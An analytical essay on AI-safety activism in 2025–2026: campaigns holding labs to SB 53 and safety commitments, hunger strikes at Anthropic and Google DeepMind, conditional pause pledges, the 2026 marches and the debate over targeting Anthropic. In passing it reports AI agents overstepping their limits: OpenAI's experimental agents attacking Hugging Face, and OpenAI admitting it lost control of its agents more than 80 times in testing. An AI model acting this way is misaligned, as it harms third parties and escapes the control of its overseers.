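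There is stronger evidence for working through regulators. While OpenAI was trying to restructure, Johnston asked people to write to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to review the plan. He did not expect them to block it, but he thought scrutiny would affect the terms. They allowed it after securing 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over the restructuring. The most important, in its view, was that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when making safety and security decisions. The outcome was roughly what Johnston predicted, but it does not show that the letters made a difference, since the officials had their own reasons to scrutinise the deal.

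Governments can influence a lab even without clear legal powers, because the lab may not want to damage its relationship with them. Activist groups have no comparable relationship to threaten. In 2026 the White House intervened over Anthropic's release of its Mythos model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argued that the White House had no specific authority to block the model and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, at the risk of damaging an already poor relationship.

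In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit arose from a July attack by OpenAI's experimental agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Midas Project had for months accused OpenAI of breaking the law, but the attack gave Bonta ample reason to sue without the group's help.

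Investors have shown less sign of pressing for safety. They put another $400 million into Cognition, evidently undeterred by its lack of a published safety policy.

### Punishing partial progress

Johnston began his argument about incentives with another group's campaign, which had criticised the labs' safety frameworks and run advertisements quoting AI leaders admitting that their technology could go catastrophically wrong. He understood the temptation to use these quotations, which would shock most people. But he thought it was good for executives to speak openly about the danger, because this led lawmakers and the public to take it seriously.

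If campaigners use an executive's candid remarks in an attack, that executive has a reason to say less next time. If a lab faces more criticism after publishing an incomplete safety policy than it did with no policy, other labs have a reason not to publish one. The attacks also shift scrutiny from companies that keep quiet about the risks to those that admit them. In Baron and Diermeier's model, firms have a related reason to hide their responsiveness, but Johnston's concern is more serious for safety because the public loses information as well as concessions.

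He proposed instead to reward companies that lead their competitors and pressure those that lag. He cited Mercy for Animals, which had praised the restaurant chain Popeyes for promising better treatment of chickens, even though the group presumably still objected to much in Popeyes' supply chain.

The best reply to Johnston is that a partial measure may never improve if nobody presses for more. Starbucks kept to its Fair Trade deal, but Fair Trade coffee remained a tiny share of its purchases. A lab that wins praise for a weak safety framework may also decide it has done enough. Executives also have other reasons to talk about risk, such as recruiting worried researchers or influencing legislation, so a hostile advertisement may not silence them.

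Activists can avoid part of this dilemma by praising a step while asking for more, as egg campaigners did with Dunkin' Donuts. A scorecard can do something similar for AI labs if it gives the lowest mark to companies that publish nothing. A lab then always gains by publishing an incomplete policy, and can gain more by improving it. Advertisements that quote only the most candid executives discourage openness instead.

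California has since made it harder for AI companies to stay silent. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The Midas Project made its first accusation under the law that February, over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, which the group said should have triggered extra safeguards against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The company admitted that its wording was ambiguous.

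In September the group alleged at least three more violations, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had promised in May to rate each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing those ratings. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Johnston stressed that the law lets companies choose their own rules and requires only that they follow them.

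These accusations are easier to defend than criticism of a company for being candid, because OpenAI could have avoided them by keeping its promises. But it could also have avoided them by promising less, for instance by never mentioning the risk ratings it was accused of not publishing. Enforcing such promises may therefore lead labs to write vague frameworks, even if it stops them from withholding frameworks altogether.

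The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives AI labs incentives both to disclose risks and to withhold them. It uses OpenAI's long record of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that the company knew the danger, and it cites OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Other labs might conclude that they should admit less. But the complaint also faults OpenAI for refusing to give investigators details of those incidents, and officials with subpoena power can penalize a company for staying silent in ways that activists cannot.

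Researchers could test which effect is larger by comparing successive versions of each lab's safety framework. They would count the specific promises that an outsider can check, such as a named test before every release, and see how the number changed after activists attacked the policy. Johnston's fear would look justified if criticised labs removed promises while other labs kept theirs, but the case for pressing partial measures would be stronger if criticised labs added promises while the others added none. Researchers could compare executives' public statements about risk in a similar way.

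Such a study would cover only a handful of labs, and activists may choose to attack a policy because it is already getting weaker. It would also need to treat changes since January 2026 separately, because SB 53 gives Californian labs a reason to publish a framework regardless of what activists do, and a new reason to be careful about what they promise in it.

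## The 2025 hunger strikes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The Midas Project wanted AI companies to write safety policies and keep to them, while other activists wanted the companies to stop developing AI. On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. Within a week, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, was fasting outside Google DeepMind in London, joined by Denys Sheremet. Both labs had a reputation for taking safety seriously, but the strikers made very different demands of them.

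### Two demands

Reichstadter called on Anthropic to stop its "reckless actions" immediately. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he wanted the company to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to explain why he thought he had the right to risk people's lives. On the first day Reichstadter left Amodei a letter with the lobby's security guard, asking for a meeting, and said he would fast until he got one. "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation," he says in Futurism's *Defiance AI-o*. Amodei could therefore have ended the strike by meeting him, without slowing Anthropic's work.

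Trazzi asked for less than Reichstadter. In his statement, reproduced in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025), he asked Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would halt development of frontier models "if all the other major AI companies agree to do so". Such a promise is a conditional pause pledge. The press sometimes confused the two demands. The San Francisco Standard, for example, reported that Reichstadter was also asking for a conditional halt.

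Trazzi stopped on 11 September, after about six days, because he had fainted and two doctors had advised him to eat. Sheremet, who had planned to fast for one to three weeks, carried on. Reichstadter was still fasting two weeks after he started, and Anthropic had not responded publicly. Trazzi said he had talked with a few sympathetic DeepMind employees, but the strike ended without a pledge from Hassabis, and neither company stopped its work.

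### Five reasons for choosing Anthropic

A few hours before he began his own strike, Trazzi defended Reichstadter's choice of target in a comment on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who worry about AI. He agreed that Anthropic was more safety-conscious than its rivals and that protesting at the most reckless company made more sense at first glance, but he gave five reasons for starting with Anthropic.

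Two of the reasons concerned Anthropic's responsiveness. Many Anthropic employees cared about safety, so a hunger strike at the entrance would cause more internal argument than at a company whose staff cared less. Trazzi believed that safety-minded employees and Amazon had been the two main sources of pressure on Anthropic in 2024 over SB 1047, a proposed Californian AI safety law. He also thought Reichstadter was much more likely to get a meeting with Anthropic's leaders than with OpenAI's.

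However, some people join a careful lab because they think AI is dangerous and want careful people to build it first. They may worry as much as Reichstadter did but still oppose a halt that would leave the field to less careful rivals. They are more likely to help activists win better testing or more disclosure.

Another of Trazzi's reasons was that Amodei had said he spoke out about the dangers of AI more than any other head of a lab, so he would look inconsistent if Anthropic acted against the striker. Global Exchange chose Starbucks partly for a similar reason. But the argument is mostly about how having Reichstadter removed would harm Anthropic. Ignoring him would do the company much less harm, and in public it did ignore him. The strike also made Amodei's candour a reason to target his company, the incentive Johnston had warned against.

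The other reasons had little to do with how Anthropic would respond. Stop AI, a group Reichstadter belonged to, had already got into trouble for protests at OpenAI in which members chained themselves to the building, and Trazzi expected that OpenAI would have removed a hunger striker sooner, which would have made a long strike there harder to sustain. He also predicted that a strike at one lab would lead to strikes at others, and within hours he was helping to make that happen. The protest spread because activists copied each other, but a responsive-first campaign would change the industry only if the labs copied each other's concessions.

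Reichstadter's remarks partly match these reasons. He complained that Anthropic was building something its chief executive admitted could kill people. He also told Sheremet the biblical story in which God agrees to spare Sodom if Abraham can find ten righteous people there, and added, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic". But Mikhail Samin, who talked to Reichstadter before the strike, thought he was mainly doing what felt right in an emergency. If Samin was right, Trazzi's reasons explain why Anthropic might be a good target, but not why Reichstadter picked it.

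### Samin's objections

Samin shared the strikers' fear that AI could cause human extinction, but he wished they had not started. In his view, a hunger strike needs a just demand, a wise strategy, supporters, and a target that will either give in or look like a villain for refusing. He thought a few outsiders refusing to eat could not realistically make AI companies halt their work. He also expected the protest to make its message look more marginal, because people who do not already believe that AI might kill everyone learn nothing from a hunger strike about why it might.

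Another commenter, who had spoken to Trazzi beforehand, objected that the threat was empty. If Trazzi was not willing to die, DeepMind could wait for him to stop. If he was willing, he would be giving up everything else he could do for the cause, and DeepMind should still ignore him. This is an extreme case of the credibility problem in Baron and Diermeier's model. Their activists carry out a threat even when doing so hurts them, so that the next firm will believe them, but a striker who dies cannot run another campaign. Sheremet had announced roughly when he would stop, so DeepMind had even less to fear from him.

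The objection is convincing if the strikers meant to coerce the company, but it matters much less if they wanted publicity, which does not require anyone to be ready to die. Trazzi replied to Samin that Business Insider had already published two articles and that he had given three interviews within a day. Samin said he would somewhat change his mind if the coverage went viral in the United States with a good message, but he considered attention a poor goal in itself, since cranks get it too.

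Trazzi also thought Samin's criticism applied mostly to the strike at Anthropic. Trazzi was asking Hassabis for a statement that seemed reasonable given what Hassabis had already said about safety, and he believed DeepMind could agree to it.

### What a conditional pledge is worth

Trazzi demanded a conditional pledge, under which a lab stops only when its rivals do. This avoids the problem that made Johnston doubt whether corporate campaigns would work on AI.

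Suppose that halting alone would cost DeepMind $10 billion, while halting along with every other major developer would cost it $1 billion. Suppose also that there are seven other major developers, each with an independent 50 percent chance of agreeing to halt. The chance that all seven agree is then less than 1 percent, so a pledge to halt if they all agree has an expected cost to DeepMind of about $8 million, far less than the $10 billion cost of halting alone. Avoiding even a modest amount of bad publicity might make the pledge worth giving.

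DeepMind would give up little by making the pledge because it will probably never take effect, and this was Samin's main objection. He thought it extremely unlikely that all the other companies would agree unless the American government told them to. He suggested asking DeepMind to call on the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same. A commenter who was sceptical of the hunger strikes nevertheless thought the demand very smart, because DeepMind could accept it while giving up almost nothing, and campaigners would gain a lot of publicity if it did. Samin agreed that the statement would help communicate DeepMind's position, but he saw no value in the commitment itself.

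DeepMind's commitment could have some value if it influenced the other companies. If it raised each rival's chance of agreeing from 50 to 70 percent, the chance that all seven would agree would rise to about 8 percent. But if even one company will never agree, the chance is zero. A government can compel that company to comply and an activist usually can't, which is a strong argument for Samin's version of the demand.

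The Bangladesh safety agreement had a similar condition, but it had a finished text that H&M could sign soon after the Rana Plaza disaster. Trazzi's pledge had no such text. It did not specify which companies counted as major, which models counted as frontier, or who would check that everyone had stopped, so the companies would still have had to negotiate these terms in an emergency.

Some people defended the strikes by arguing that activists needed only one chief executive to respond publicly, because those who stayed silent would then look like villains. Samin disagreed and offered to bet that a response from Hassabis would not make Amodei look particularly bad. He accepted that it might lead a journalist to ask Amodei the question, and that Amodei could then no longer act as though he had not heard it.

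### The parliamentarians' letter

DeepMind was already under pressure over an earlier promise when Trazzi arrived. On 29 August 2025, PauseAI UK released an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians of several parties, after its members had emailed their MPs to ask for support. The signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne, according to TIME. They accused DeepMind of violating international safety pledges by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without details of its safety tests. Nolan (2025) also covered the letter in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

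Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 summit in South Korea. The campaigners complained that it published its first safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro almost a month after the public could use the model. They also said that Google had not disclosed whether any government had taken part in the testing, even when reporters asked. A Google spokesperson replied that it had shared the model with outside testers and with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, though the institute received it only after the release on 25 March.

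The letter thus drew a small but specific disclosure from Google, which had previously declined to give a reporter the same information. Google could answer without slowing its research, and it could not easily call the demand unreasonable, because the parliamentarians were holding it to its own commitments. The egg campaigners have the same advantage when they press companies over broken cage-free pledges. The method can work on an unfriendly target, but only one that has promised something an outsider can check. Neither striker could point to a promise by Anthropic or DeepMind to halt.

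### What Hassabis said later

At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he said, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), which quotes the journalist Robert Wright's account. AI safety advocates applauded online. Wright thought it was an easy thing to say, since nobody expected all the other companies to agree any time soon.

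This was close to what Trazzi had wanted, but it was not a pledge. Chang asked what Hassabis would advocate, whereas Trazzi had asked what DeepMind would do. Hassabis also set a harder condition, saying a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

Hassabis went further in July. His essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed an American standards body for AI, funded mostly by the industry and overseen by the federal government. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices Wall Street brokers. Labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, and testing would later become compulsory. Semafor reported that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the tests revealed major risks. Hassabis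 told Axios that the heads of the other major labs agreed in broad terms, and that he wanted the body running by the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

The July plan resembles Samin's suggestion more than Trazzi's. A government-backed institution would bring the companies together, and they would slow down in response to danger rather than because of matching promises. By then other labs were making similar proposals. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compared Hassabis's plan with those of Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, and found that Amodei wanted a stronger regulator, a federal agency with the power to block model releases from the agency's first day.

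A month later Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reported that the lab would no longer have an independent chief executive and would become fully part of Google. If Hassabis had made Trazzi a personal promise in 2025, someone else would have had to decide within a year whether it bound the company. Activists who want a lasting pledge therefore need the company to adopt it formally, which in DeepMind's case probably means persuading Google.

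### Whether the strike contributed

In *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi 2026), published about two weeks before Hassabis spoke at Davos, Trazzi presented a 22-minute documentary as his answer to Samin's doubts. He cited coverage by The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News and support from DeepMind employees, but mentioned no concession by the company. During the strike, Samin had invited him to post predictions, which would have made it easier to judge whether the protest worked.

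The best evidence that the strike influenced Hassabis is the similarity between Chang's question and Trazzi's demand. The strike may have made the idea of a conditional pause more familiar to journalists, or DeepMind employees may have discussed it with their managers. But it is also an obvious question to ask a chief executive who warns about AI while racing to build it. Chang could settle part of this by saying why she asked.

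Hassabis's earlier views are a reason to doubt that the strike changed his mind. He told Chang that he was already on record as wanting the best researchers to work together on the final steps towards human-level AI, in an AI equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory. He said this had always been his "dream". Before either strike began, TIME's article on the parliamentarians' letter also noted that he had spent years warning about catastrophic risks.

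The link between the strike and Hassabis's July plan is even weaker. In the ten months between them, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House, which had preferred to leave AI companies alone, and Hassabis was encouraged by his talks with officials. Semafor also connected his proposal to "Plan A", in which several influential researchers had called for international collaboration and a coordinated delay. These developments gave him better reasons to publish a detailed plan in July than the protest the previous September did.

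The strike therefore probably had little effect on what Hassabis believed, though it may have had a small effect on when he said it. The campaigners who targeted Home Depot also had trouble claiming influence, because Ron Jarvis said that RAN had not changed the company's path. When activists choose a target because it already half agrees with them, they are more likely to hear what they want, but it is less likely that their campaign caused it.

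### Whether one chief executive's answer moves the others

There is little sign that Hassabis's "I think so" put the other labs under pressure, which suggests that a single answer is not enough to isolate them. At the same Davos meeting, Amodei discussed how geopolitical competition stood in the way of a coordinated slowdown, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*. That March, activists including Trazzi still had to march on Anthropic to ask Amodei for a pause commitment.

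A stronger case came a year after the strikes, on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on labs to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk endorsed it within about an hour, Altman soon after noon and Hassabis that evening. Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, so Amodei's statement apparently moved even a reluctant rival.

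Amodei was not responding to a hunger striker, though, and the other companies had their own reasons to agree. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) describes how a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic had just left the industry, saying that people building AI privately believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. American elections were less than two months away, and legislators were demanding action. Berkowitz suggested that endorsing restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

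The executives had also agreed to much less than a halt. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed any coordinated slowdown. Under the pledge that Trazzi had requested, Zuckerberg's refusal alone would have left DeepMind free to continue.

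## Pressing every lab: the 2026 marches and the dispute over sparing Anthropic

After the hunger strikes, Michaël Trazzi stopped choosing between labs. On 21 March 2026, Stop the AI Race, a group he helps run, led nearly 200 people to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and asked all three chief executives for the same promise. Earlier that month, other protesters had gone only to OpenAI, and several of them were devoted users of Anthropic's Claude. Holly Elmore, who also campaigns for a pause, argued that activists should not spare Anthropic.

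### One demand for every lab

Stop The AI Race (2026) used its event page to ask each chief executive to commit publicly to "pausing frontier AI development if every other lab does the same", the same conditional pledge Trazzi had sought from DeepMind. In support, the organisers cited Hassabis's answer at Davos, Amodei's remark there that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race, and a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing if another lab came closer to human-level AI. Anthropic had dropped its own pause commitment a month earlier, which gave the marchers a grievance against even the most safety-focused lab.

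When activists demand that a lab stop unconditionally, their choice of lab matters a great deal because it determines which company falls behind its competitors. If Anthropic alone stopped, its customers and researchers could go to OpenAI. Under a conditional pledge, each lab would stop only if the others did, so no chief executive could complain that the campaign favours a competitor, and the organisers could make the same demand outside every office.

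OpenAI and Anthropic could each promise to pause if the other pauses, and both could keep that promise without ever pausing, because neither has to stop first. A commenter on the LessWrong post *You should come to the AI protest* preferred that each lab promise to stop once every major lab has made the same promise, so that the last lab to sign triggers the pause. Trazzi may have had something similar in mind, since exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* quotes him as saying that once everyone agreed, "we can enforce this".

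Activists can make the same demand of every lab without spending the same effort on each. Suppose four labs have independent chances of 80, 60, 40 and 10 percent of making the pledge. The chance that all four make it is 1.9 percent. Adding ten percentage points at the most willing lab raises that chance to 2.2 percent, while adding ten at the least willing lab doubles it to 3.8 percent. Even if the same effort gained only two points at the least willing lab, the result would be slightly better than gaining ten at the most willing one. Activists who need every lab to agree therefore have reason to concentrate on the least willing lab. Starting with the most willing one makes sense only if its answer influences the others. In this example, a ten-point gain there would match a ten-point gain at the least willing lab only if it also raised the least willing lab's chance from 10 to about 18 percent.

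In practice, the marchers pressed the labs they could walk to. No San Francisco march went to Meta, whose chief executive later opposed any coordinated slowdown, and none could reach DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI in China. Press coverage also made the list of targets look shorter. Futurism described the March protest mainly as a demonstration outside Anthropic for a "complete stop" to AI development, and mentioned OpenAI and xAI only later. Its readers would have thought that activists had singled out Anthropic and made a much more drastic demand.

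The simplicity of the demand did attract some supporters. The writer Robin Sloan joined the next San Francisco march, in July, because the companies could conceivably meet its demand. Sloan would have stayed away from a march against AI in general.

### Later marches

Trazzi called the March protest the biggest AI safety protest in American history. A London protest in February was larger, and PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people at it. The table lists the main marches for a pause.

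| Date in 2026 | Route | Turnout | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London: OpenAI, Google, Meta | Over 300 | Chief executives should publicly support a pause |
| 21 March | San Francisco: Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Nearly 200 | Conditional pause pledge |
| 11 July | San Francisco: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Hundreds | Conditional pause pledge, with China included |
| 17 September | San Francisco: OpenAI, Anthropic, City Hall | About two dozen | The city should enforce a pause |
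| 21–22 November | London | Hundreds | A pause and stricter regulation |

The July turnout figure comes from Hunter's *Photos* (2026), the September figure from Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026), and the November figure from Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*. The September march took place on a Thursday morning at a few days' notice, so its low turnout does not necessarily mean the movement had shrunk.

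The marchers' demand changed more than their numbers did. In September Trazzi said that Amodei and Altman had both called for government intervention but Washington had not responded, so the marchers would ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency". In October Stop the AI Race was a partner in a national walkout, according to Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. Protesters gathered outside OpenAI that day, but KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that they wanted Congress to act. By then the campaign was no longer purely private politics, since protesters were gathering at the labs to make demands that government officials would have to grant.

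### What the companies answered

Anthropic came closest to giving the pledge. In June, its *When AI builds itself* warned that AI systems might eventually design their own successors. Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if the other frontier labs did the same and developers could verify it. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes the passage with evident scepticism. Trazzi objected that expecting to pause is not a commitment to do so. His objection is fair, because Anthropic could change its expectation without breaking a promise, and its condition depended on verification systems that did not exist.

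OpenAI took a different position in a report published the day before Anthropic's post, arguing that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The companies' positions then moved closer. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

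Before the March protest, SFist (2026) remarked that the organisers did not spell out what a pause should accomplish. Amodei (2026) offered an answer in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models could teach them much, so he thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, regardless of what its rivals did. The other steps required cooperation between companies or governments.

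But Amodei did not accept a pause. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training, and in November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Calling a pause infeasible is compatible with the June post, because nobody could yet verify one, but calling it undesirable is harder to reconcile with that post, since a company that holds this view has little reason to help bring a pause about. The American government also opposed a pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted the Treasury's objection that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The July version of the pledge largely meets that objection, since the labs would have to stop only if China did too, but if the Treasury is right about China, the pledge would never take effect.

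The marches probably explain little of this shift. Anthropic based its June post on its own figures for how much of its code Claude was writing, and Altman linked his change of tone to the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Protesters may have helped employees feel they could speak up, but these technical developments came first and were far more significant than a march of a few hundred people.

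### The protest against OpenAI alone

On 3 March, less than three weeks before Trazzi's march, about three dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters. OpenAI had just replaced Anthropic as the military's main AI supplier. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk". A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using ChatGPT.

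The protesters had no single demand. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes people worried about surveillance, killer robots, data centres and billionaires, as well as a professor who feared human extinction. Some wanted OpenAI's employees to resign. Most of those the reporter met used AI regularly. Many had recently switched away from ChatGPT, and several others already preferred Claude.

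Posts about leaving ChatGPT were attracting tens of thousands of upvotes on Reddit, but upvotes don't show how many people cancelled their subscriptions. By the end of February, OpenAI's annualised revenue was $25 billion. A million cancellations would have been a remarkable achievement for the organisers. At $20 a month each, they would have cost OpenAI $240 million a year, about 1 percent of its revenue, which it could have afforded.

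OpenAI went back to the Pentagon to seek more safeguards in its contract after an earlier attempt had failed to reassure the public, but it kept the work. The wider outcry probably encouraged it to renegotiate, though the protest was only a small part of that outcry. In a leaked memo, Amodei had dismissed the safeguards OpenAI first accepted as "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". However, he was a competitor who had just lost the business, and he later apologised for the memo's tone.

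This was a laggard-first campaign. The activists chose OpenAI because it had done something Anthropic had refused to do, and customers could easily move to a substitute, as British motorists could during the StopEsso boycott. But the difference between the companies was narrower than the protesters implied. Claude had already helped analyse data for American strikes in Iran, and Anthropic had recently entered a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone swarms. One protester said the week's events had pushed her towards Google's Gemini, although Google had a military contract too. A boycott over all military work would have left her few alternatives. The organisers could have named a clear one if they had objected only to the specific uses Anthropic had refused.

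### Elmore's case against sparing Anthropic

The title of Elmore's *Anthropic delenda est* comes from the Roman senator Cato's insistence that Carthage must be destroyed. She thinks every company trying to build superintelligence does the same basic harm, but that Anthropic also does another, which she calls "safetywashing". She argues that by presenting itself as the responsible lab, Anthropic persuades people that someone can build superintelligence safely. People who believe that one company is good then hesitate to oppose the industry, which benefits the less careful companies. She also argues that Anthropic's reputation drew idealistic young people who wanted to make AI safer into making it more powerful.

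Her other argument is that if activists attacked only xAI, OpenAI and DeepMind, and succeeded, Anthropic would be "the last one standing" and the activists would have won the race for it. She also thinks that the usual complaints against other labs, such as offensive chatbots or a dishonest chief executive, do not apply to Anthropic, and that only opposition to building superintelligence at all applies to every lab equally.

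Elmore's argument does not depend on Anthropic being likely to concede. Trazzi argued in 2025 for protesting there partly because its staff and leaders would respond, which is a responsive-first argument. If Anthropic proved unwilling to concede anything, a responsive-first activist would try another lab, while Elmore would have no reason to leave. That activist would also welcome a new safety policy and show it to OpenAI, but on Elmore's reasoning the policy might make things worse by improving Anthropic's image. In terms of the model, she is claiming that damage to this firm's reputation is unusually valuable in itself, whatever the firm then agrees to do.

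### The case for sparing the most careful lab

Amodei's November essay gives the best argument for leaving a careful lab alone, though he was not writing about protesters. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and its rivals copy it to compete for staff and customers. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. He believes this works best when the careful company leads. If he is right, a campaign that makes Anthropic lose its lead also weakens the pressure on other labs to act responsibly.

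Economic theory gives this argument some support. In Abito, Diermeier and Besanko's model, activists do better to press the firm inclined to do less when the product is close to a commodity. Chatbots fit that description, since people can move from ChatGPT to Gemini within a week.

A campaign against Anthropic alone could also divide the people whose help activists need. *You should come to the AI protest* told lab employees that they would be supporting a shared goal, not opposing their employer. An Anthropic employee could much more easily join a march on every lab than help destroy Anthropic. Tyler Johnston's worry about punishing candour also applies.

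Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies most directly to Amodei. He argues that a company that races to build superintelligence in order to lead on safety pushes its rivals to race as well as to work on safety, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate". He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can set an example from second place. If so, an activist who slowed Anthropic down would weaken its influence without ending it, and the whole field might move more slowly.

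### How the arguments fit the events of 2026

The fear that protests would weaken Anthropic against its rivals looks exaggerated at their present size. *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Anthropic made its stock market debut in November, after two San Francisco marches for the pledge had stopped at its door, while OpenAI, the only target of the March boycott, had postponed its own share sale. Protesters are unlikely to have caused either event. The Pentagon's decision threatened Anthropic's business far more than any march did. The same facts weaken Elmore's "last one standing" argument, since activists who cannot yet bring down one lab need not worry much about bringing down three and leaving the fourth. Both arguments would matter more if a boycott ever led a large share of customers to leave.

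The evidence on caution is mixed but mostly reassuring. After the March protest, Anthropic became more outspoken about the risks and brought in outside evaluators. But the marchers criticised every lab, so Anthropic could not have avoided criticism by saying less. A sustained campaign against Anthropic for its candour would be a better test of Johnston's fear, and activists have not yet run one of any significant size.

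Elmore's claim that a trusted lab gives the others cover is harder to test. The Claude users outside OpenAI partly fit it, because they opposed one company while paying another to build the same technology. But they still came to protest, and having a lab they trusted made it easier for them to boycott OpenAI. Jacob Coxon's career supports her point about recruitment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because he considered it more cautious, and he left the industry in September, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. He had already been training models at OpenAI, though, so Anthropic's image influenced his choice of lab more than his decision to work in AI.

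The public record on regulation counts against her view. She says Anthropic's private lobbying resembles that of other labs, a claim outsiders cannot easily check. In public, Amodei has proposed legislation that would limit how fast AI can improve itself, and American lawmakers called for new rules after Anthropic researchers spoke about the dangers. Warnings from inside a lab known for caution seem to have made the industry easier to regulate, at least in the autumn of 2026.

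Marching on every lab avoids much of this dispute. No lab gains an advantage over another, employees can take part without singling out their own company, and nobody has to vouch for Anthropic. But activists lose some focus, and a crowd that visits three offices in an afternoon puts little pressure on any one lab.

### How Anthropic treats protesters

Anthropic's treatment of Guido Reichstadter gives some reason to doubt that it is responsive to outside activists. His hunger strike lasted 30 days, according to Futurism, and the company never answered him in public. Starbucks, by comparison, readily met its critics even while refusing their demands.

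In 2026 Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system for monitoring activists. On a podcast the year before, one of its security managers said that Samdesk, a risk-detection contractor, had once alerted the company that protesters had moved a demonstration to an earlier time. The extra hour's notice allowed Anthropic to bring an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. A 2026 job advertisement for an intelligence specialist listed "activism" among the threats to investigate, along with terrorism and crime. Anthropic also told The Wall Street Journal that it tracks worrying behaviour through a "person-of-interest process", and it has reported people to the police. One man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". He later said he was joking. Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment.

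Much of this is ordinary security, and any company would take the message about the rifle seriously. A firm can also watch protesters closely and still give them what they want. But the advertisement does not distinguish peaceful activists from dangerous ones, and the manager on the podcast described the demonstration purely as a disruption to avoid. The protests also don't seem to have started a conversation with the company. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reports that AI researchers and local people demonstrated at Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, and that police arrested some of them. The arrests are weak evidence about Anthropic, since police can act without a company's encouragement. OpenAI, which served subpoenas on Johnston's group, has hardly been more welcoming.

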